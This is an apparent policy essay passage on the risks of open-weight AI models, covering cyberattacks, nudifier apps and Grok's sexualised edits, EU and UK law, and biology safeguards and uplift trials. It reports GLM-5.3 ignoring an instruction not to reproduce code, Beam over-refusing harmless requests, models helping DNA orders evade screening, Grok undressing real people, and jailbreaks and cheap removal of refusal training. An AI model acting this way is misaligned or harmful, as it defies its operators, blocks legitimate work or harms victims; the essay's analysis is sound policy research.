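On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The paper concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

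Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments distrust open ones, but the evidence about safeguards is strong. Irregular encountered no refusals in its tests. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 usually refused openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request didn't mention a malicious purpose. In any case, people who download a model can remove its refusals.

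The warning also shows how short a head start can be. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would not have models like Mythos for at least six months. The weights of GLM-5.3 were available within about five months of Glasswing's launch, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

Z.ai had argued at the launch that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needed "an open shield", according to Axios. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools too, instead of a few providers of closed models controlling them. This is a good argument against giving such tools only to large companies. But a small team could also use a hosted model that was open to everyone, so Z.ai would still have to explain what publishing the weights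 adds.

Freely downloadable models make their users less dependent on the provider. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 from a utility in Kenya the way the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn in June. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models of its own, though he also has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips they run on.

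Other supporters doubted that the danger was so great. The newsletter article on GLM-5.3 suggested that people might be more alarmed than the threat warranted, because Kimi K3 had failed to achieve any of the most serious exploits. That was a reasonable argument in August, but Kimi K3 is a different model and scored much lower than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

### Attacks on record

All of these tests measure what a model can do in a laboratory, but it is much harder to find out what attackers have done with open models. Greig (2026) reports that Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, so most of this period came before the open models that worry people most. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to study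 patches and attack people who haven't installed them, but attackers can do that with hosted models too.

The closest case to a documented attack with an open model is an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents, Axios reported. An agent is a program that gives a model tools and a series of tasks. An open-source agent can direct a hosted model as easily as a downloaded one, so the finding does not establish that the attackers used an open model, or that the attack would have failed without one.

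The evidence on hosted models is much more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The people in those records had no role in securing them and probably cannot change their identity numbers.

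Anthropic also found criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others stole an access key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it to access Claude for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Being able to cut off a user does little to help victims until the provider notices the misuse.

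None of the cyberattacks involved Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable had been generally available for less than three months by the end of August, and only approved organisations could use Mythos.

In these reports, attackers did much more harm with hosted models than with open ones. But Anthropic could describe its cases in detail because it had records of them. If the same criminals had run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, investigators would have had only the traces left on the victims' computers, which may not show which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all. The small number of known cases involving open models could therefore mean that attackers rarely use them, or that they use them often without anyone noticing.

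### Do attackers avoid models that can watch them?

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2's release, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that hosted models are safer because attackers know the provider can see them. He says that someone who attacks with a hosted model has to keep opening fake accounts and persuading the model to help. Even if this works, the provider keeps a record that investigators can later use to learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon", a prison in which guards can see every inmate, and thinks it limited attackers' use of AI agents.

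Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that cost. It was the first open model that many people considered good enough to work independently on long tasks. It runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which a criminal could keep in a warehouse. Saxe expects a black market in private access to such models, like the existing markets in stolen passwords and malware.

Anthropic's record suggests that monitoring deters at most some attackers. Spies and criminals used Claude for months even though they must have known that Anthropic could be watching. The thieves with the stolen key disguised their requests as someone else's. But the record includes only people who were not deterred, and nobody can count those who stayed away. Monitoring also helped after deterrence failed, because Anthropic shut the attackers out and shared what it learned with the authorities.

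Open models also have drawbacks for criminals. A reader commenting on Saxe's article asked why attackers hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's models, and suggested that large models are hard to run and that companies hosting them can monitor their customers. A black-market host would spare criminals the work of running a model, but they would have to trust another criminal who could read everything they typed. Monitoring therefore probably does deter attackers, but less than Saxe thinks, and it mostly deters opportunistic ones, who won't assemble the computers needed to run a large model themselves.

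Saxe does not want to ban open models, because attackers already have them. Saxe argues that defenders should get the best closed models as soon as possible, even if attackers sometimes get access too. In Saxe's view, restricting Mythos kept it from defenders while attackers could use a nearly equal model in private. CAISI's scores suggest that GLM-5.2 was much less capable than Mythos Preview, which weakens this argument for June 2026. The argument became stronger in the autumn, once GLM-5.3 was available to download.

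Saxe wants the models to reach companies' security departments and security vendors. Most rural hospitals would benefit only through the vendors.

### What defenders have done with open models

The clearest defensive success is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help. The field tests of GLM-5.3 also provide evidence. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the groups that worked on them with Z.ai, including Tsinghua University, Nankai University, a Tencent security laboratory and the security company Qi An Xin. These large, expert organisations worked with Z.ai before the weights were public. Their discoveries can protect ordinary users once maintainers repair the software, but they don't show that a small organisation could have found the same flaws.

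Open models have advantages for small defenders who can run them or know someone who can. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation can examine private code and security records without sending them to anyone else. However, the organisation must then control access, keep logs and watch for mistakes itself. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer.

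GLM-5.3 may also be a risky assistant for people who can't supervise it. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. Irregular advises organisations to test how well such a model obeys restrictions before letting it act more freely. A hospital's only technician would most like to leave the model running unsupervised, but is the least likely to have time for those tests.

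*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3. Z.ai also invited maintainers of open-source projects to have a GLM model scan their code. Both offers could save volunteers money, and neither requires them to run anything themselves. But the scans run on Z.ai's own computers, so the company could have offered them without releasing the weights. They also produce more reports for people who already have too many. VulnCheck found that between September and November Anthropic's ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Volunteers would gain more from a tool that also wrote and tested the repairs, if they could trust it.

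There is little evidence that small organisations have used open models to protect themselves. Companies describe what such users could do, and the low prices make it plausible that some volunteers are already doing it. But there is no public count of the clinics, charities or small projects that have fixed flaws with an open model, or of the attacks those repairs prevented. Z.ai could provide some of this data by adding the number of repairs to its ledger, as Anthropic does on its dashboard.

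Some of the most exposed equipment may be hard to protect with any AI model. A security practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open models to do the most damage to industrial controls, old security cameras and the systems that run buildings. Owners seldom patch this equipment and often don't know which devices they have. An attacker with an open model can search for flaws in an old camera for a few dollars, but a clinic that owns the camera may have to replace it.

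## Whom do freely available image generators harm?

A clinic can find flaws in its own software with the same AI model its attackers use. But if a classmate makes a fake nude picture of a girl, having the same image generator won't help her prevent the picture or get it taken down. In Commey's formula, the technology's usefulness to her (*q*) is zero.

Open image models benefit other people, such as artists who want a cheap tool and researchers who want to study one. Developers of fake-detection software may also need them, which could help the girl indirectly. But she mainly depends on someone keeping the tool from people who would misuse it, or getting the picture removed.

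### From a model to an app

The supply chain for fake nudes starts with a general open-weight image model, such as Stable Diffusion. Other people fine-tune it, then share the modified versions or small add-on files online. A business then builds a website or app that uses a model to turn an uploaded photo into a fake nude. Customers of these "nudifiers" don't need skill or a powerful computer.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the biggest nudifier sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026. At least two sent users' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites also relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta.

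| Link in the chain | Who can act | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image model | Its developer | Add safeguards before release | Users can remove them from a downloaded copy |
| Modified versions and add-ons | Sites that host model files | Delete them | People can post them elsewhere |
| Nudifier sites and apps | Regulators and police | Fine or close them | Many operate from other countries |
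| Services that nudifiers rely on | App stores, search engines, advertising and payment companies | Refuse to deal with them | A nudifier can return under a new name |
| Finished pictures | Social networks and other websites | Take them down | People have already seen them |

A determined offender can run a modified model at home without using a nudifier service, but a bored classmate probably won't. Opportunistic misuse like the classmate's had a large effect on which policy performed best in Commey's simulation. Closing nudifiers could therefore protect many girls even though the models remain available.

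### Counts of images and reports

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the analysts recorded age and gender.

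Videos have increased even faster. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up 26,362%, which implies only 13 the year before. Many showed real, recognisable children. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, adds that 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

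Children in the UK can also report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. The figures in the last two rows below come from IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* and ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The reports in the third row come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

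| What the IWF counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse images, excluding videos | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |
| AI-generated abuse videos | About 13 in 2024 | 3,440 in 2025 |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| Reports from children who believed an image of them was fake | 397 in all of 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 |
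| Those reports in which analysts confirmed illegal abuse material | 221 in all of 2025 | 268 in the first half of 2026 |

These figures don't measure how many children have been victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child. The 6,310 images could therefore show far fewer children. But analysts can't count pictures that stay on somebody's computer or in a private chat.

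The children's own reports are closer to a count of victims, though they miss children who are too ashamed to report or don't know the service exists. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some fakes may not involve AI. The service only began asking children in 2025 whether they thought an image was fake, so some of the increase may come from more children using that option.

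Researchers have to examine a defined group of people to estimate how common the abuse is. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

This definition is broad. Fake sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time, about 3% of the female members. Another 22 members appeared on pages with a link to a nudifier beside their biography or official portrait. Others appeared only in search results for pages whose material had been removed or that may never have had any. Politicians are much better known than most people, so neither percentage applies to women in general.

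### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added picture editing to its chatbot Grok. Users of the social network X asked it to put real people in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could have refused all these requests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days were sexualised, using a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. According to The New York Times (2026), the sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

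The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH used AI to help classify the images and did not check whether the people in them had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, so the estimate of 3 million images is not a count of victims.

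A separate analysis by The New York Times put the number of sexualised images of women over nine days at 1.8 million or more. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of image, but both are far too large to have come from a few determined offenders.

xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent. Paying users are easier to identify, but the first change still let anyone with a subscription continue. Even after the second, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. Some governments had banned Grok by then, notably Malaysia's, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates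 Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that later safety measures led some of them to lift their bans.

The company therefore took more than two weeks to restrict what it could have blocked from the start. On CCDH's figures, each day of delay before 9 January meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. A company that hosts a model can stop abuse, but this protects people only once the company acts.

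If xAI had published the weights instead, it could not have added restrictions to copies people had already downloaded. But those users would not have had a social network that posted each picture for them. Grok may have done more harm in two weeks than many open models have, because it was easy to use and its pictures appeared where the victims' friends could see them.

Nobody can test that comparison properly, because images made on home computers leave no public record unless somebody shares them. CCDH could count Grok's images because they were public.

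### Should the law target models or misuse?

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against restricting the release of open models, while accepting that open image generators had already proved riskier than closed ones. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, they wrote that people had widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When someone used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, a fix quickly followed. Narayanan and Kapoor said such a fix would have been impossible with an open model.

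They opposed restricting release because image generators had become so cheap to train and run that there were too many potential offenders to police. They thought measures against misuse, such as cracking down on platforms that distribute the pictures, were more justified and easier to enforce. They also worried that a few technology companies would gain too much power, and saw open models as a remedy.

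Child-protection groups want developers to act earlier. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, said technology companies must build tools that nobody could use for such abuse, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out most open image models, since people can retrain them. More practically, the IWF also wants companies to test and safeguard their models before releasing them. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a poll in which 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI is safe by design, though a poll can't show whether that is possible.

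Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that banning new image models would not stop people from making fake nude photos, because capable models are already on thousands of computers. Their argument is weaker for abilities that existing models lack. An analyst looking only at still images in 2024 would have missed the danger of the abuse videos that the IWF found in 2025, whichever models produced them. Removing pictures from platforms also comes too late for a girl whose classmates have already shared a fake nude of her.

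Laws against nudifier apps and models modified for abuse avoid some of these problems. They apply before anyone makes a picture, and they leave artists free to use general models.

### The European ban

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law, which bans companies from offering a system in two cases:

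- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A nudifier falls under the first case. Grok, as it worked in early January, would probably have fallen under the second. Users also break the law if they use any AI system for this purpose, including a lawful one whose safeguards they have bypassed. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

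The law is less clear about what it requires of developers who publish weights. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems. Someone who adapts an open model to undress people and offers it as a finished system can therefore break the law. But Alexandersson thinks it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing the weights alone.

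The second case also depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open models, cites research in which removing the safety training from one of Meta's language models cost less than $200. If regulators consider that a minor change, a developer could be responsible for safeguards that users can cheaply remove, but if they consider it significant, weak safeguards might be enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

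AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, warned in April that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much. It argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final law partly does this through its test of reasonable safeguards.

When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must also take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives open-source release as an example of a factor to consider. This is fair, since developers cannot correct downloaded copies, but it means that those who give up control may have less to do after release. Regulators should therefore expect more of them beforehand.

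### Laws in other countries

The UK has also made it an offence to make or supply nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is guidance for police on the new offences. British law forbids adapting AI models to make child sexual abuse material or distributing such models, and developing one carries a sentence of up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA.

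Other laws punish the person who makes the picture. In England and Wales it is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask another person to make one. In South Korea, creating a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). A penalty for watching could reduce demand, but to enforce it police would have to find the viewers.

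In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to distribute such images. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026, which Tech Jacks Solutions describes as the first conviction under the law. American and British rules also require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours, whereas Shultz and colleagues found that EU law sets no fixed deadline. Two days is quick for a company, but a girl may have to go to school while the images are still online.

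### The first day of the ban

On the morning the European ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The only one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Being based in the EU may have made that site easier for regulators to reach, but this is only one case. Green members of the European Parliament, who wanted strict enforcement, had commissioned the research.

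The sites mostly relied on a tick-box asking users to confirm that they had consent, which would not stop anyone willing to lie. To avoid undressing a real person, the testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This does not prove that the sites would do the same to a real woman without her consent. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process photos, or creating a legal way to test them with donated pictures of real people.

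Enforcement had barely begun. The European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services, while Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. Search results can also remain after a site is taken down. Shultz and colleagues found such results for 26 members of the European Parliament, and they want search engines to delete all results for a site once the authorities have seized it.

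Visits to the sites will give an early sign of whether the ban works. They had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and that number should fall if regulators close them or app stores and search engines stop sending people there. But users could move to new sites that nobody is counting yet, or run a downloaded model themselves. Regularly surveying children and adults about whether anyone has made such a picture of them would be a better test, because it could detect the harm whichever tool the offender used.

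## Can dangerous capabilities be removed before an open release?

Regulators have to pursue nudifiers partly because open image models can make nude pictures of real people. If developers could remove a dangerous ability before publishing a model, regulators would have much less misuse to police.

This would matter most in biology, where defences take much longer to arrive than software fixes. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first thoroughly tested vaccines were ready in record time that December. Even so, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. If an open model helped someone start an epidemic, the poorest countries would probably wait longest for protection again.

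### Bird flu research without the methods

Scientists had a similar argument in 2011 about two research papers. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003.

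In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the general findings without the methods or other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would look for a way to give the full papers to people who needed them. Three months later the board changed its mind and approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

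By then the board knew more about the danger and the benefits. Fouchier had explained that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, so the altered virus was less deadly than many people had assumed. Health officials in countries with outbreaks also wanted to know which mutations helped the virus spread, so they could look for them in samples from local poultry and patients.

Some of these countries were poor, and foreign laboratories relied on them for samples. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it expected companies in rich countries to turn them into vaccines that it couldn't afford. Keeping the results from such countries would have given them another reason to stop sharing samples. The argument was weaker for a country that couldn't sequence viruses quickly, since it could do little with a list of mutations.

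A partial release works only if someone can separate the useful information from the dangerous information. The same list of H5N1 mutations could help a health ministry recognise a dangerous strain or help a skilled laboratory make one. Officials also never found a practical way to share the full papers only with the laboratories and ministries that needed them.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The most common safeguard in AI models is refusal training, in which the developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, shows how much the results vary among open models. Before releasing Beam's weights in November 2026, Reflection tested it and 12 other open models on 542 biology requests.

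Under the test's criteria, a model should refuse 398 of these requests if the user's identity is unknown. Beam refused 64.6% of them. Only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1%, and ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less. Beam also answered 97.2% of the 144 harmless requests, so it wrongly refused the equivalent of about four.

Refusals have a larger downside than these figures suggest, because 149 of the 398 requests concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused 67.3% of those. The test counts these refusals as successes, even though they could block legitimate work such as vaccine research. In a broader test on other subjects, Beam declined or sidestepped nearly one in five harmless requests. Reflection AI found that teaching the model to refuse more harmful requests tended to make it refuse more harmless ones too, although a larger model made about half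 as many of these mistakes.

Refusal training is also easy to undo, so it mainly deters casual users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers reversed it at negligible cost.

### Leaving out hazardous texts

A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering hazardous texts out of a language model's training data.

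According to Maiwald and colleagues, the filtering made a 6.9-billion-parameter model worse at answering dual-use questions, and studies of such filtering have found that it leaves other abilities largely intact. Restoring the lost knowledge took far more computing than undoing refusal training, but they estimate it would still cost less than $100.

That estimate assumes that the person already has suitable data and the skill to use it, which most beginners lack. But only one person has to succeed, because anyone who restores a model's abilities can post the altered copy for others. Filtering also controls only what a model has learned, so the model can still use a document that somebody gives it.

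A newer technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part before release. The developer can then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to trusted users. This is close to what the biosecurity board first wanted for the bird flu papers, and it is easier to arrange for a hosted model. A laboratory in Jakarta could use the complete model without holding a copy that someone might steal, but it could also lose access at short notice, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June 2026.

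### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to design medicines and predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA from many forms of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

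Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this kind of safeguard on protein models. They trained some models on all the available data and others without viral proteins, then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results. A score of 1 means a model ranked the mutations in exactly the right order. The table shows how much the scores rose from the smallest models (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion).

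| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

As model size increased, the filtered models improved almost as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. Filtering appears well targeted on average, but its effect varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, it lowered the score by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

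These two figures are rough because they come from only six and nine sets of experiments. If they are right, the filter could make the model much less useful for some HIV research while barely reducing the information it can provide about flu. A developer who chose the filter to prevent a flu pandemic would then harm HIV patients while providing very little protection against a pandemic.

Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, to about $80 for the largest model. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which would deter a curious student but not a well-funded group.

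Researchers have also improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities since its release, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have performed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a filtered model may still contain hazardous knowledge that ordinary tests miss. A low test score at release is therefore weak evidence that filtering removed a dangerous ability.

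### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Weak safeguards matter less if a model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place that summer with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, using a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

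Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

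AI helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and AI models working alone often did better than the novices using AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The main models in this study were hosted, so in 2025 an open model might not have added much to what a patient user could already get from them.

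*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. But a later analysis makes the laboratory result less reassuring. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models had often given bad advice about choosing materials, a step that requires no practical skill.

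The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for one task, but only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, or 21% of the 56, which suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill. Among the 29, however, as many as 41% succeeded at the hands-on part. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the participants.

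*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. If so, correct advice from a model could greatly help someone who has those skills but does not know what to do with them.

The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to current open models, though it probably applies to those of its own time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models have improved since then. In Reflection AI's tests, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and Beam scored highest. A typical expert scored below 31%.

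### Reflection's trial of 20 people

Reflection AI also ran a small trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus from a past pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none did laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

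Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but this trial is far too small to show that. If a quarter of all novices could write a good plan with Beam, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of ten participants managed it. The trial also had no group without AI. The Kimi user who scored 56 matters even if that score is an outlier, because one person who succeeds is enough to cause a pandemic.

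The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because similar open models already exist. Shevlane and Dafoe warned about this reasoning. It may be correct for Beam, but the next developer can now count Beam among the existing models.

Better trials are affordable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, less than 1% of the cost of training a leading model. Time is the bigger problem, because the work took four people more than a year. At that speed, a trial's results come out after the developer has replaced the model, which is too late if the weights are already public.

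### Staged and tiered release

A developer that can't remove a dangerous ability can still release the model gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers had published their own version, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

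Releasing GPT-2 in stages made some sense, because researchers could study how people used the smaller versions and no single fake article was likely to be a disaster. A staged release would reveal less about biological risks, because nine months might pass without anyone attempting an attack, and a small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on evidence of safety. A developer would publish the weights only if it had credible evidence that it could reduce the risks effectively. This is better than a fixed delay, such as the two weeks Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, but it requires all developers to use similar standards. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

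In biology, the evidence could include protection outside the model, such as a government requirement that companies making DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request. An attacker with a downloaded model would still need materials, so this check would keep working after the weights were public. But it shouldn't be the only protection, because in Reflection AI's computer tests, some open models could partly help an order get past such checks, and Beam never refused the task. Nobody placed a real order, so these results don't show what a supplier would catch.

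### Deciding which attacker to test for

A safety test can look reassuring because the people in it did not resemble a real attacker. James Zhang recommends that developers describe the attackers they are worried about before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

The 153 novices in the laboratory trial had little experience and no helpers, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and up to 156 hours to work. Reflection's participants had five hours and no laboratory. Neither group resembles a biology graduate with a year to work on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial excluded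 anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it didn't measure how much such people would gain.

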